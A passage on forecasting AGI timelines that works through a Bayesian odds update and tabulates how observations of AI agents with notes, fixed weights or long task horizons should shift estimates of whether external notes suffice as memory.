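Someone who sees a 50% chance that notes are enough starts with odds of 1 to 1. If an agent with notes kept pace with people through fifty tasks, and this result was four times as likely if notes are enough as if they are not, the odds would rise to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A model proving another famous theorem would hardly change the forecast, because that is about equally likely either way.

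| Observation | How it should move a forecast |
|---|---|
| An agent with notes keeps pace with people over fifty related tasks, and a wiped agent of equal cost does not | Strongly towards notes being enough, and towards an earlier date for AGI |
| The agent with notes levels off while the people keep improving, even with notes by an experienced employee | Strongly towards notes not being enough, and towards a later date unless weight updates work |
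| A copy trained on the same experience does much better than one with good notes | Strongly towards lasting change inside the model, but towards an earlier date for AGI if the training is cheap |
| A wiped agent with a larger budget matches the agent with notes on work that depends on experience | Towards memory mattering less than either side thinks |
| An agent halves its failure rate in a month and clearly beats a fresh copy | Towards learning on the job before 2032, with the method deciding which side gains |
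| Agents pass most stages of SlopCodeBench with only their own code to go on | Moderately towards files being an adequate memory for programming |
| METR's horizon reaches a month on self-contained tasks | Towards greater capability, but only slightly on memory |
| The same horizon holds for tasks on which experienced employees are much faster than newcomers | Moderately towards fixed weights being no obstacle |
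| A developer releases a model with a ten times larger context window | Hardly at all, unless its scores also rise over long sessions |
| A model with fixed weights proves another famous conjecture | Towards greater capability, and hardly at all on memory |
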